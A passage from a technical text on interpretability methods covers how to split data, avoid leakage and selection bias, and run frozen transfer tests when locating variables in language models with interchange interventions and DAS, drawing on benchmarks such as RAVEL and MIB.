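| DAS, multi-task | 60.1 | 65.6 | +5.5 |

Whole-state patching involves no learning, so the one-point difference between its scores on the two test sets probably reflects a difference in their difficulty. Against that baseline, ordinary DAS does slightly better on new templates than on new entities, and multi-task DAS does much better on new templates than on new entities. Multi-task DAS leads ordinary DAS by 8.3 points on new templates but by 3.6 on new entities, so a researcher who tested only on new templates would overestimate the gain from multi-task training.

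The number of parameters may be part of the reason. Huang and colleagues tried subspaces of up to 2,048 directions in a state with 4,096 entries, and large ones usually did best. By the earlier formula, a subspace of 2,048 directions has about 4.2 million free parameters, while selecting neurons takes only 4,096. But ordinary DAS had just as many free parameters and a much smaller gap, so parameter count alone doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the extra training objective gave the larger subspaces more facts about particular entities to learn.

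Linear probes show a far bigger gap. On familiar entities in new templates, their accuracy was at least 0.99 for all 23 attributes. On new entities, it was 0.96 for a city's continent, 0.78 for its country, 0.18 for its latitude and 0.03 for the definition of a verb.

This drop is not entirely due to memorisation. Almost every verb has its own definition, so a classifier can hardly name the definition of a verb that was not in its training data. An interchange intervention avoids this problem because it only has to move the information, and the network then produces the words. The familiar-entity scores are more informative because they show that a probe can be nearly perfect on new sentences for attributes that it cannot predict at all for new entities.

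Templates can leak in the opposite way, by carrying familiar content into the test set in new words. *MIB* poses each of its arithmetic problems in six wordings. If a researcher split these questions at random and put 80% in training, a test question would almost certainly have at least one of its other five wordings there. The sum of 13 and 25, for example, would then appear in both training and test, in different wordings. All wordings of a problem therefore belong in the same part of the split.

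### Mirrored pairs

When researchers use each pair twice, with base and source exchanged, as in *CausalGym*, an edit that fits one version will usually fit the other. If they create the mirrored pairs first and then randomly assign 80% of all pairs to training, about 80% of the test pairs will have their mirror image in the training set and so will hardly be new. Splitting by input prevents this because both versions contain the same two inputs. If researchers also hold out some pairs of inputs seen in training, they have to hold out the mirror images of those pairs too.

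### Variables that change together

Some mistakes go undetected under any random split because the data contain no cases that would reveal them. In the equality task, suppose the researcher uses only inputs on which L and R are both true or both false, such as (A, A, B, B) and (C, D, E, F). If the first is the base and the second is the source, replacing L makes it false and leaves R true, so the output should be False. Replacing R by mistake would also give False.

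The two variables give the same answer on every pair of such inputs. A direction that carries R would therefore score 100% as the location of L, even on new inputs of the same kind. But when the source is (C, C, D, E), L is true and R is false, so replacing L leaves the output at True while replacing R changes it to False. The test set needs such pairs, and the training set should have them too.

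Real data do not always include pairs that differ in one attribute but not the other. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, a city's country determines its continent. Paris and Rome differ in country but not in continent, so pairs like this one can show that an edit for continent also changes the country. Hardly any pairs differ in continent but not in country. The remaining option is to prompt the edited model for the other attribute, which is why the benchmark also scores whether other attributes stay the same.

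### Keeping only what the model gets right

*MIB* leaves out inputs that the unedited model answers wrongly, and other studies also select data by the model's accuracy. Huang and colleagues kept the entities and templates on which Llama2-7B did best, which reduced the cities from 3,552 to 800 and the city templates from 150 to 90. The model's average accuracy on the remaining data was 97.1% for cities and at least 94% for the other entity types. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition based on *MIB*, used only combinations of model and task with at least 75% accuracy.

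Keeping only the inputs a model answers correctly makes sense if the aim is to explain how it succeeds, since on the other inputs it does something else. But filtering can change the chance level. Suppose a model gets 95% of ABAB sentences right and only 20% of ABBA sentences, because it tends to answer with the second name. If the two patterns were equally common before filtering, 83% of the remaining sentences are ABAB. Two sentences drawn at random now share a pattern 71% of the time, up from 50%, and on all of those pairs the unedited model already gives the predicted answer.

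Filtering also narrows the claim, since a score on the easiest 800 cities may not hold for the other 2,752. Researchers can address both problems by restoring the balance after filtering, stating how many inputs they removed from each part, and also reporting the score on the unfiltered test set. They should never filter by the edited network's answers, since this would remove the failures the test is meant to detect.

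### Choosing by test score

Some settings of an intervention, such as the layer, the subspace size and the random seed, are usually not learned by gradient descent. If a researcher tries many settings and reports the best test score, the test set has become part of the training. For example, suppose an intervention has 50% accuracy, which is chance, at each of 32 layers, and the researcher tests each layer on 50 independent pairs. The best of the 32 scores will average about 65%. With 1,000 pairs, it will average about 53%. Neighbouring layers tend to succeed or fail together, so the real inflation is usually smaller.

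Huang and colleagues chose the subspace size on the development set, but they report the layer with the highest test score. Because they chose from the same 32 layers for every method, this probably affects the scores more than the comparison between methods.

The main charts for the equality task in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* show the best of ten runs, with the average marked separately. Chance variation in the test set cannot explain the high scores, because with 10,000 pairs it would move a score by only about half a percentage point. The best run shows what a map can achieve, but a typical run may score lower, so a researcher who claims to have found a variable should report the average too.

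*MIB* gives each choice its own data. Researchers find their intervention on the training set, tune it on the validation set and try out new ideas on a public test set. The final score comes from a private test set, which they never see. They upload the trained intervention and the benchmark's operators run it. Arad and colleagues list the sizes:

| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
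|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Multiple choice | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| School science, easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| School science, challenge | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |

For indirect object identification, the private test set also uses names and objects that appear in neither the training set nor the public test set. This resembles the disjoint-names experiment, so a drop from the public to the private score would suggest that an intervention depends on familiar names or objects. Checking for this matters more as methods become more flexible. The only team that entered the shared task's competition for locating variables used low-dimensional and non-linear projections, and made significant gains over earlier methods. A private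 test on a trained model can show whether such an intervention works for new names, but the same test on an untrained model would be needed to show how much of the intervention's success comes from the projection itself.

The multiple-choice task is a much weaker test. It has only 110 training questions, each asking for the colour of an object that the prompt has just described. Llama-3.1 8B, one of the benchmark's models, has states with 4,096 entries, so by the argument in the previous section a single direction could fit almost any labels on those questions to first order. The 50 private questions would probably expose an intervention that had only memorised the training set, but they are too few to separate interventions with similar accuracy. At a true accuracy of 80%, a 95% interval on 50 independent questions extends about 11 percentage points either way.

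### Counting inputs instead of pairs

The same calculation on pairs can be badly wrong, because pairs that share an input are not independent. The 380 pairs of unseen inputs in the earlier example come from only 20 inputs, and each input appears in 38 of them. If the edit mishandles one input, all 38 pairs may fail.

Suppose a pair succeeds only if the edit handles both of its inputs correctly. With one bad input among the 20, IIA is 342/380, or 90%. With two it is 81%, and with three it is 72%. Now suppose each input has a 90% chance of being a good one. The expected IIA is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Treating the 380 pairs as independent gives a standard error of 2.0 points:

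√(0.81 × 0.19 / 380) ≈ 0.020

The correct standard error, which accounts for the shared inputs, is 12.1 points, six times as large as the one that ignores them. Forming more pairs from the same 20 inputs would not reduce it. A researcher who relied on the smaller figure could easily mistake chance variation in which inputs were sampled for a difference between two methods.

A simple remedy is to resample the test inputs. The researcher draws 20 inputs at random from the 20 test inputs, allowing repeats, and computes IIA on all pairs of different inputs among those drawn, with an input drawn twice counting twice. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give an approximate interval. This interval reflects only the variation due to the choice of test inputs. Measuring variation between training runs requires retraining the intervention with other seeds.

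If several inputs share a name, the researcher should estimate uncertainty by resampling names rather than pairs. Huang and colleagues' entity split has about 15,000 test pairs for cities but only 200 test cities, a quarter of the 800 in total. The number of cities limits the precision of the result far more than the number of pairs does.

### A split for indirect object identification

The following design applies all of this to the ABAB or ABBA variable in a language model. The numbers are only an example.

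1. Take 240 first names and divide them into 120 for training, 60 for validation and 60 for testing. Within each part, group the names into fixed couples, so that no name belongs to more than one couple. Divide 20 sentence templates into 10, 5 and 5, and give each template its own objects and places.
2. Write four versions of every combination of couple and template, using both orders of the names and both patterns. The 30 test couples and 5 test templates give 600 sentences.
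3. Run the unedited model on all sentences. If it gets any of the four versions wrong, remove all four. This keeps the two patterns equally common. Record how many sentences each part loses, and keep the removed ones for a separate, unfiltered score.
4. Form pairs only within each part, always with different couples in base and source. Let half of the pairs agree on the pattern, and let each source sentence appear equally often with bases of either pattern. Keep mirrored pairs together.
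5. Train on the training part, but hold back some of its pairs. Use the validation part to choose the layer and the number of directions. Then freeze the interventions from several seeds, run each on the test part once, and report the average.

Step 4 uses different couples in the base and the source so that transferring the pattern and copying the answer give different results. Suppose the base names Juana and Kristi, and Kristi gives something away. The pattern is ABBA, and the answer is Juana. If the source has the same names in the same order but Juana is the giver, the pattern is ABAB, and the answer is Kristi. Setting the base's pattern to ABAB should change its answer to Kristi, but so would copying the source's answer. If the source instead names Omar and Lena, with Omar as the giver, an edit that transfers the pattern still gives Kristi, while one that copies the answer gives Lena.

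The researcher can then report four scores, using the held-back training pairs for the first and combining names and templates from different parts for the next two:

| Names | Templates | What a drop from the first row would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| training | training | (starting point for comparison) |
| test | training | the edit depends on familiar names |
| training | test | the edit depends on familiar wording |
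| test | test | it depends on names, wording or both |

For the second row, it is also worth testing pairs in which only the base or only the source has new names. The researcher computes the intervals by resampling the 30 test couples. Five templates are too few to resample, so it is better to list each template's score.

The last step is to train the same kind of intervention on a copy of the model with random weights, using the same sentences and the same split. If this intervention also scores well on new names in new templates, the alignment map can learn the pattern without the trained weights, and the high score on the trained model is not good evidence that the model itself learned the pattern.

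## Transfer to new inputs and new counterfactual sources

Holding out names, entities and templates gives test inputs that are new but of the same kind as the training inputs. A stricter test is to freeze the learned intervention and apply it to another kind of input, such as prices in pounds when all the training prices were in dollars. The new kind of input can be the base, the source or both, and the results can differ between these cases.

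### What the base and the source contribute

One can rewrite the subspace patch so that the two inputs stand apart. The patched state is

(I − PPᵀ)h_b + PPᵀh_s

where I is the identity matrix. The source supplies only the k coordinates inside the subspace. The base supplies the rest of the state and, in a language model, the states at all the other positions in the text, which later layers also use. A new source therefore tests whether the subspace holds the variable's value, in the same form, on an unfamiliar kind of input. A new base tests whether the network still takes its answer from that subspace in an unfamiliar setting.

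Either test can succeed while the other fails. Suppose a state has two coordinates, a and b, and the network outputs True if a + b is positive. A researcher trains an intervention on English inputs, where a is +2 when the variable is true and −2 when it is false, and b is always 0. The intervention learns to copy a. The network also answers French and German inputs correctly, but stores the variable differently:

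| Input | a | b | As the source, with an English base | As the base, with an English source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | ±2 | 0 | works | works |
| French | 0 | ±1 | fails, because a + b = 0 | works, because ±2 outweighs ±1 |
| German | ±2 | ±3 | works | fails, because ±3 outweighs ±2 |

A French source has no value in *a* to copy. A German source has the right value in *a*, but the intervention leaves a German base's own value in *b* unchanged.

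An intervention can pass a test in which both the base and the source are new, yet fail when only one of them is. Suppose that on Spanish inputs the network stores true as −2 and false as +2, and the later layers allow for this whenever the text is Spanish. Spanish sources then work in Spanish bases, but mixing Spanish and English gives the wrong answer, whichever language is the source.

The parameters have to stay frozen because the test is meant to show whether the subspace learned on English inputs carries over to French ones. An intervention retrained on French pairs would learn to copy b and score 100%, but that would only show that French inputs have some subspace for the variable. Retraining would also create another opportunity for label leakage.

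Before the test, researchers should freeze every choice that could adapt to it, including the layer and the random seed. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes doing this in a search for the carry digit in four-digit arithmetic. The researchers trained interventions on 1,024 pairs, used 256 tuning pairs to compare layers, positions and seeds, and then froze the best intervention before testing it on 64 other pairs. The held-out pairs were essential because the chosen subspaces filled about half of a state with 4,096 entries, enough to memorise the training pairs. But all the pairs have the same format, so the test covers new problems of the same kind and doesn't show whether the intervention transfers to other kinds.

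### Four hypotheses about prices

Wu and colleagues ran an early set of frozen tests in 2023, in their study of how Alpaca decides whether a price lies between two bounds. All amounts were between 0.00 and 9.99 dollars, and the bounds were 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart, because Alpaca made too many mistakes outside that range. The four hypotheses were:

- Left Boundary: the model stores whether the price is above the lower bound, and checks the upper bound in the last step.
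- Left and Right Boundary: the model stores the results of both checks as separate variables, then combines them.
- Mid-point Distance: the model stores the midpoint of the two bounds, then checks whether the price is within half the interval's width of it.
- Bracket Identity: the model stores the whole interval as one variable, then checks whether the price is inside it.

All four algorithms give the right answer to every question, but they predict different results for swaps. Suppose the base question is whether 1.50 is between 2.50 and 7.50, and the source question is whether 9.50 is between 3.50 and 8.50. Both answers are no. Under Left Boundary, the stored variable is false for the base and true for the source. After the swap, the base's price counts as above the lower bound, and since 1.50 is also below 7.50, the answer should become yes.

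Wu and colleagues trained a separate intervention at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt, in each of seven layers. They trained each intervention on 20,000 examples, tested it on 1,000, and reported the best of three seeds. The boundary hypotheses' best scores (0.90 and 0.86, given earlier) are slightly above Alpaca's accuracy on the task, which can happen when a swap puts the model in a state from which it answers better. Mid-point Distance peaked at 0.70, close to Bracket Identity's 0.72 and not far above chance.

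For the boundary hypotheses, IIA was high at a token just after the price, around layer 10, and again at the last token in later layers, with low scores in between. This would make sense if the model finished the checks near the price and later copied the results to the last token, where it answers. The other two hypotheses did not show this pattern.

### New prices, contexts and answer words

They then froze the rotations and changed the task in three ways. The table gives the best IIA in each setting. The last column shows how closely the scores at all layers and positions correlated with those in the main experiment.

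| Setting | Hypothesis | Alpaca's accuracy | Best IIA | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds 5.49 and 8.49 (used for training) | Left | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Bounds 2.51 and 5.51 | Left | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Irrelevant sentence at the start | Left and Right | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no" | Left and Right | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

For the test with new bounds, Wu and colleagues first retrained the intervention on questions that all used the bounds 5.49 and 8.49. The intervention could have learned the fixed rule "above 5.49" instead of the general rule "above the lower bound". Once the bounds change, the fixed rule misclassifies any source price between 2.51 and 5.49. If prices were spread evenly, this would affect about 30% of the sources and lower IIA by about 16 points. IIA did not fall, so the intervention had probably captured the result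 of the comparison.

GPT-4 wrote the irrelevant sentences, such as "Koalas start each day with a long nap." Adding them also moved the price later in the prompt. IIA fell by only three points from the main experiment's 0.86.

New answer words reduced the best IIA just as little, but they changed the pattern of scores more. The correlation was 0.87, and it rose to 0.92 when Wu and colleagues excluded the top three layers at the last token. In those layers, the model seems to have already combined the results of the checks with the words it will output, so an intervention trained on "yes" and "no" doesn't work with the new ones.

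A related test used only questions that Alpaca got wrong, and the best IIA was still 0.71. The researchers suggest that the model uses the same mechanism on these questions and narrowly misses the right answer. This explanation is hard to judge without a chance-level IIA for such an unusual sample.

The tests have two weaknesses. First, the rotations were frozen but the location could change, because the best IIA is a maximum over all layers and positions in the new setting. The high correlations make it unlikely that this mattered much. Second, base and source changed together, so the tests cannot separate reading a value from using it. They also do not rule out the possibility in the Spanish example that the model stores the value differently in the new setting and adjusts for the difference later. Pairs with a "yes" or "no" source and a "True" or "False" base would have tested this.

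The same applies to *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, in which Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied texts where an object has one colour in reality and another in a painting, a belief, a memory or a hypothetical. They trained a DAS subspace on one kind of context and applied it unchanged to the others. In Qwen2.5-3B, intervening on this subspace switched the answer to the alternative colour in 81–85% of cases, far more often than intervening on a random subspace of the same size. The subspace therefore matters in many contexts, but this result doesn't show whether a value taken from a belief would also work in a hypothetical. Testing that requires pairs that mix the two contexts.

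### The same tests on random weights

Wu and colleagues also trained an intervention on the first layer of a network with Alpaca's architecture and random weights. This network got almost none of the questions right. IIA after training ranged from 0% to 69%, depending on the token, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 66%. So at best the intervention had learned to make the network output "yes" or "no", but had learned little about which of the two to output. Wu and colleagues could also make the network output unrelated words such as "dog" or "give".

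This intervention's IIA dropped to 0% in all the robustness tests, and it was also 0% on a second random network. Wu and colleagues concluded that the tests had resolved the question, since the interventions on the real Alpaca had passed them.

The control provides limited evidence because the intervention barely separated true from false even on familiar inputs. It shows that a frozen test can detect an edit that forces the model to output certain words, but not that the test would detect an edit that had learned to compute the variable. The RevNet in the random Pythia model is a more demanding case because it had perfect IIA on familiar names and still failed the frozen test with new names.

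### New sources in familiar bases

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) changed only the counterfactual sources. They wanted to predict whether a model's answer to an unfamiliar question was correct. They reasoned that if the model had solved the question in its usual way, the variables it normally uses should be in their usual subspaces.

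They trained DAS on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs of familiar questions that the model had answered correctly. They then froze the subspace, took its value from an unfamiliar question, and inserted that value into several familiar ones.

For example, suppose the source asks whether £5.00 is between £3.00 and £8.00, and the model says yes. The base asks whether $2.00 is between $4.00 and $9.00, and the answer is no because the price is too low. If the source's subspace records that its price is above the lower bound, inserting that value into the base should change the base's answer to yes. If the answer stays no, the model probably did not reach its answer about pounds in the usual way, and its answer about pounds is less trustworthy.

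The test sets contained equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. The score is the probability that the method ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. When the questions used a different currency symbol, the method scored 0.86, compared with 0.91 for familiar questions. The model's own confidence scored at most 0.63 on the changed questions. When the researchers replaced American names with Chinese ones in indirect object identification, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%, but the method scored 0.997. The method scored highest in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings they tried.

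Scores this high would be very unlikely if the frozen subspace held nothing useful on the new sources. They show that swaps from correctly answered questions succeed more often than swaps from wrongly answered ones, but not how often either succeeds, so they are not interchange intervention accuracies. The choice of measure also matters. A version that scored the opening tokens of the model's reply, instead of extracting the yes or no, fell from 0.79 to 0.62 when the currency changed.

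A swap from a new source can also fail even when the intervention is sound. Huang, Tao and their colleagues noticed that the model may skip the check against the upper bound when the price is below the lower bound, since the answer is already no. The source then has no upper-bound result to copy, even though the model answered correctly.

Comparing familiar and unfamiliar sources in the same bases shows how much worse an intervention works when the source is unfamiliar. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) describes such a comparison for prompts that ask for a given function in a given language. One edit is computed only from prompts in the base's language, and another only from prompts in other languages. These edits are differences between average states, so they have no parameters trained on the answers, but the same comparison would work for a learned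 subspace.

### Relabelled answer options

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, November 2026) reports a test that changes the base and the source independently. The test used Gemma 2 2B on the multiple-choice task from *MIB*, with the position of the correct option as the variable. For example, a base question might list four colours under the labels X, C, P and A. If the source's correct option is the fourth, the edited model should answer A, whatever label the fourth option had in the source.

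Muratore and Mathis trained three kinds of intervention, each with 16 directions in layer 17 at the last token. One was ordinary DAS, one used the model's own probabilities for the four labels as training targets, and one used only the model's top answer. All the training questions had capital letters as labels. They then froze the interventions and relabelled the options with lowercase letters or digits. The table shows how often the model gave the label at the source's position, with a range where the three interventions differed.

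| Test | Learned interventions | Whole-state patching | No edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase labels in both | 100.0% | 100.0% | 33.3% |
| Digits in the source, capitals in the base | 92.4–95.8% | 86.0% | 33.3% |
| Digits in the base | 45.3–49.3% | 7.3% with capitals in the source, 49.3% with digits | 32.0% |

The perfect score with lowercase labels does not by itself show that the interventions transfer the position of the source's answer. Both questions use the labels a to d, so copying the source's letter gives the same result, and whole-state patching also scores 100%. A separate test rules out copying. When only the source had lowercase labels, none of the learned interventions ever made the model answer with the source's lowercase letter.

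Each score, including the one for no edit, is an average over three groups of pairs. In one group, the correct option has the same position in base and source, so nothing should change and the unedited model is nearly always right. In the other two groups, the unedited model is always wrong. If the interventions do no harm in the first group, they succeed on about 89–94% of the pairs that need a change when the source has digits, but on only 20–26% when the base has digits.

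The model answers 95.0% of digit-labelled questions correctly, so it can handle digit labels. The high score from digit-labelled sources shows that it also stores the position of the correct option in the usual subspace on those questions, in a form that works with letters. But when the model has to answer with a digit, changing the stored position usually does not change the answer. As in the earlier German example, the model does not depend on it alone.

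Whole-state patching, which copies the entire state at that location, reached only 49.3% when both questions had digit labels, but 100% when both had lowercase labels. The trouble with digits therefore cannot simply be that training chose the wrong 16 directions, since replacing every direction does no better. Much of what determines the answer must lie elsewhere, perhaps at the option tokens, where later layers could still read it. Repeating whole-state patching at other layers and positions of digit-labelled questions would show where.

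The same frozen interventions work well with digit-labelled sources, which leakage would not explain. Without this control, a researcher might have taken the low score as a sign of leakage. The result does limit the claim about the model, because at this location the position variable largely controls the answer to questions with letters but not to questions with digits.

### A base that has already done the work

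The same problem has arisen with a different kind of learned intervention. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, studied how Llama-70B finds an item of a given type in a list, such as a fruit. They focused on attention heads, which gather information from earlier positions in the text. Each head has a query vector that determines which positions it draws on. They trained a mask on 1,024 examples to select a small set of heads whose queries to copy from source to base. If the task is to find a fruit in the source and a vehicle in the base, the edited model should pick the fruit from the base's list.

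Every training prompt was in English, with the items on one line and the question after them. The selected heads kept most of their effect when the base prompt was in another language or formatted its list differently. They worked poorly when the base prompt put the question before the list, even though the researchers tested only on prompts that the model answered correctly.

Sen Sharma and colleagues traced the failure to a second way the model can solve the task. When the question comes before the list, the model can check each item as it processes the list and store the result with the item. Copying the query for "fruit" at the end of the prompt then comes too late, because the model has already marked each item as a vehicle or not.

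## Transfer to other tasks and other variables

A more demanding test than changing the currency or language is to freeze a learned intervention and apply it to a different task. Suppose a subspace carries the sum when a language model completes "6+8=". If the model also adds 6 and 8 to work out which month comes six months after August, the subspace should carry 14 there too, even though the question is in words and the answer is "February". The test checks whether both tasks use the same variable, stored in the same place and in the same form.

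If a subspace holds only a city's country, replacing its contents should change the model's answer about the country but not its answer about the latitude. An edit that overwrote everything about the city would also change the country, so that change alone doesn't show that the subspace holds only the country. A test across variables therefore needs some pairs on which the edit should change the answer and others on which it should not.

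### One direction for several constructions

In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" is the object of "liked", although it comes much earlier. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after the verb the gap. The sentence can end after "liked" because its object has already appeared. "I know that the man liked" still needs an object, such as "him". Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, asked whether Pythia models handle such sentences with one shared mechanism. They used seven constructions:

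| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question, "know" | I know who the man liked | I know that the man liked | full stop / him |
| Embedded question, "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked | I wonder if the man liked | full stop / him |
| Direct question | Who did the man like | Did the man like | question mark / him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | The boy and the man liked | was / him |
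| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | It was clear that the man liked | full stop / the boy |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | That the man liked | was / it |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked | Actually, the man liked | full stop / the boy |

Each construction also had versions about things instead of people, with "what" or "which" in place of "who", and longer versions with two clauses.

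The researchers used DAS to learn a single direction at each layer and each word from the filler onwards. They trained some directions on a single construction and others on all the constructions but one. Each construction contributed 200 sentences and their counterparts to the training set. The researchers then froze the directions and tested them on 400 sentences from every construction. The scores are logarithms of changes in odds, as in *CausalGym*. For each word, they used the layer with the highest average score.

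The table gives average scores for the 1.4-billion-parameter model when one construction was left out of training. The scores are calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' regression. Percentages are relative to the first column.

| Edited word | Trained construction, same kind of object | Held-out construction, same kind of object | Trained construction, other kind of object | Held-out construction, other kind of object |
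|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 4.04 | 1.98 (49%) | 1.16 (29%) | 0.54 (13%) |
| "the" | 3.97 | 2.45 (62%) | 2.55 (64%) | 1.83 (46%) |
| Noun | 2.99 | 1.95 (65%) | 1.59 (53%) | 0.95 (32%) |
| Verb | 11.55 | 10.83 (94%) | 7.09 (61%) | 6.77 (59%) |

At the filler, a direction trained without the construction multiplied the odds by about seven, compared with about 57 for constructions included in training. At the verb, transfer was almost complete, and the small remaining difference was not statistically significant. Results were similar in the two larger models, with transfer of 41–46% at the filler and 88–97% at the verb.

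Embedded questions and relative clauses benefited least from directions trained on the other constructions. Directions trained only on embedded questions worked well on other constructions, while those trained only on relative clauses did not. Pseudo-clefts received the most transfer. In a sample of 16,622 English sentences, Boguraev and colleagues counted 504 relative clauses and 308 embedded questions, but only six pseudo-clefts. They propose that a model develops separate mechanisms for common constructions and reuses them for rare ones that resemble them. Topicalization is as rare as the pseudo-cleft but received little transfer, which they attribute to how little it resembles the common constructions. This explanation is plausible, but it allows for exceptions, and seven constructions are too few to test it.

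Transfer from one clause to two was weaker. In "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", directions trained on one-clause sentences worked at positions up to "nurse", lost much of their effect at "said", and partly recovered by "liked". The early success is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears, because the model processes text from left to right and its internal states up to "nurse" cannot depend on whether a second clause will follow. Success at those positions shows only that the edit still has its effect later in the longer sentence.

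### When two tasks share answer words

The transfer at the verb may be nearly complete only because the direction acts on the model's next-word prediction. The verb is the last word before the answer, and by the late layers the prediction there is largely fixed. Four of the seven constructions have a full stop as an answer, and four have "him". A direction that merely made the full stop more likely and "him" less likely would transfer between many of these constructions, even if the model processed each of them differently.

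The two explanations can mix, as a small example shows. Suppose the state has two coordinates. The first, v, records whether the sentence has a filler, and the second, y, records how strongly the model already favors a full stop over "him". Later layers add the two, so the score for the full stop minus the score for "him" is v + y. In the training task, source and base differ by 2 in each coordinate. In a task with the same answers but no fillers, they differ only in y. In a task with fillers but unrelated answer words, they differ only in v, and only v affects the answer.

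| Direction | Effect on training task | Effect with same words, no filler | Effect with filler, new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler only, (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Words only, (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Both, (1, 1)/√2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The mixed direction has the largest effect on the training task, so gradient descent would favor it. Because it also has some effect on both other tasks, a positive transfer score between tasks with the same answer words would not show how much of the direction concerns fillers.

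To separate the explanations, Boguraev and colleagues built a control from ordinary verbs that keeps the answer words but removes the shared variable. "Last night some man ran" can end there, while "Yesterday that boy liked" needs a word such as "him". The two answers are the same as for embedded questions, but neither sentence has a filler. A direction that only made the full stop more likely should work here as well. For one-clause sentences, however, transfer to this control was significantly weaker at every word than transfer from one filler-gap construction to another. The same was true of a second control, in which the model had to choose "is" after "boy" and "are" after "boys".

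The verb control is a fair test only at the verb. Before the verb, the control sentences differ only in irrelevant ways, such as "Last night" versus "Yesterday", so there is no information about the coming answer for a direction to copy. Even a direction that represented only answer words would fail there.

Direct questions provide further evidence against the shared-words explanation. They are the only construction with a question mark as an answer, so a direction trained on the other six was not trained to produce one. Yet transfer to direct questions was better than to embedded questions, whose answers were all in the training data. If shared words alone explained transfer, embedded questions should have had the better result. However, a direction that favored sentence-ending punctuation in general could make both the full stop and the question mark more likely.

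Some dependence on particular words probably remains. At the verb, a new construction reduced the effect by only 6%, but changing the object from a person to a thing reduced it by 39%, even within trained constructions. That change usually replaces "him" with "it" among the answers, but it also replaces verbs such as "liked" with verbs such as "built", so the answer words may account for only part of the reduction.

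The colour experiments of Steele and colleagues raise the same question, because all the contexts in their main experiments used the same four colours, and a subspace of up to four directions is large enough to encode which colour comes next. They also designed sentences about other properties, such as height, mood and wealth, to distinguish a general marker of context from a colour-output axis. This complementary control keeps the variable and changes the answer words. Success on it is strong evidence for a shared variable, but failure is harder to interpret because the direction may come from a late layer where the variable has already merged with the answer words, as in Alpaca.

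### From sums to months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* describes a test in which the answer words have almost nothing in common. DAS, trained separately on addition and on questions about months, weekdays and hours in Llama-3.1-8B, found subspaces for each task's result in layer 18, with 8 directions for months and weekdays and 16 for hours and addition. IIA on test pairs was between 85% and 98%.

Those scores are weak evidence about unfamiliar inputs. The month task has only 288 possible questions, and the model answers about 190 of them correctly. The researchers sampled 4,096 pairs of these correctly answered questions and split the pairs at random, so the test pairs were mostly new combinations of familiar questions. Moving values between tasks gives much better evidence, because no training pair combined an addition problem with a question about months.

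If the source is "6+8=" and the base is any month question, the edited model should answer "February", since 14 is two more than 12. Such patches gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time on each of the three tasks. Random guessing would be right about 8% of the time for months, 14% for weekdays and 4% for hours. For months, the patches succeeded about as often as the unedited model answers ordinary month questions correctly.

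The researchers also tested the reverse direction by copying states from month questions into addition problems. For "What month is six months after August?", the predicted answer was 14. The model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114, and it never answered with a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but the model gave different numbers for them after the patch, so the subspace must have carried more than the word "March".

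The test with hours is weaker in this respect because both tasks have numbers as answers. Patching from "6+8=" gives the right hour whether the patch transfers the sum or only makes the model more likely to output "14". Only sums above 23 distinguish the two. If the source is "20+10=", transferring the sum should produce 06:00, while copying the answer should produce 30.

Each patch used the union of the source task's and the target task's subspaces, which is up to 24 directions for addition and months. The result shows that the two tasks share information in a form the model can use, but not that the subspace learned on addition is enough by itself. Testing each subspace separately would show whether it is.

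A further experiment avoids the union by using linear probes trained on addition problems. The probes read the sine and cosine of the sum for several periods, such as 10, which tracks the last digit. Their directions were then used to change the sum in the other tasks. For example, "What is four months after March?" involves the sum 7, and setting the sum to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, the edits moved the model towards the intended answers on all three tasks. The probes were trained only to read sums, without access to the model's outputs, so training could not have taught them to raise the probability of particular words. But the edits had to be ten times the natural strength, and they largely failed on some questions, including "three months after January". The periods to edit were also chosen for each task by comparing the probes with that task's DAS subspace,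 so the method used some information about the new task.

The weekday results provide less support. Patching from weekdays into addition consistently gave numbers four higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. The researchers used this offset to predict the results of the reverse patches, which is a reasonable test. In the probe experiment, however, they counted Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2, because this gave the most consistent results. Choosing among seven possible numberings after seeing the results makes the test easier to pass.

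### What an edit should leave unchanged

None of these tests would detect an edit that changes too much. The *RAVEL* benchmark of Huang and colleagues does. Suppose the base city is Paris and the source city is Tokyo, and a researcher has trained a subspace for the country. After the swap, the model should place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The benchmark measures both requirements on new cities:

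- The cause score is the share of pairs on which the target attribute takes the source's value.
- The isolation score is the share of pairs on which another attribute keeps the base's value, averaged over all the other attributes.

The overall score is the average of the two. Ordinary DAS trains only for the cause score. Multi-task DAS adds a second term to the loss:

Loss = cause loss + average isolation loss over the other attributes

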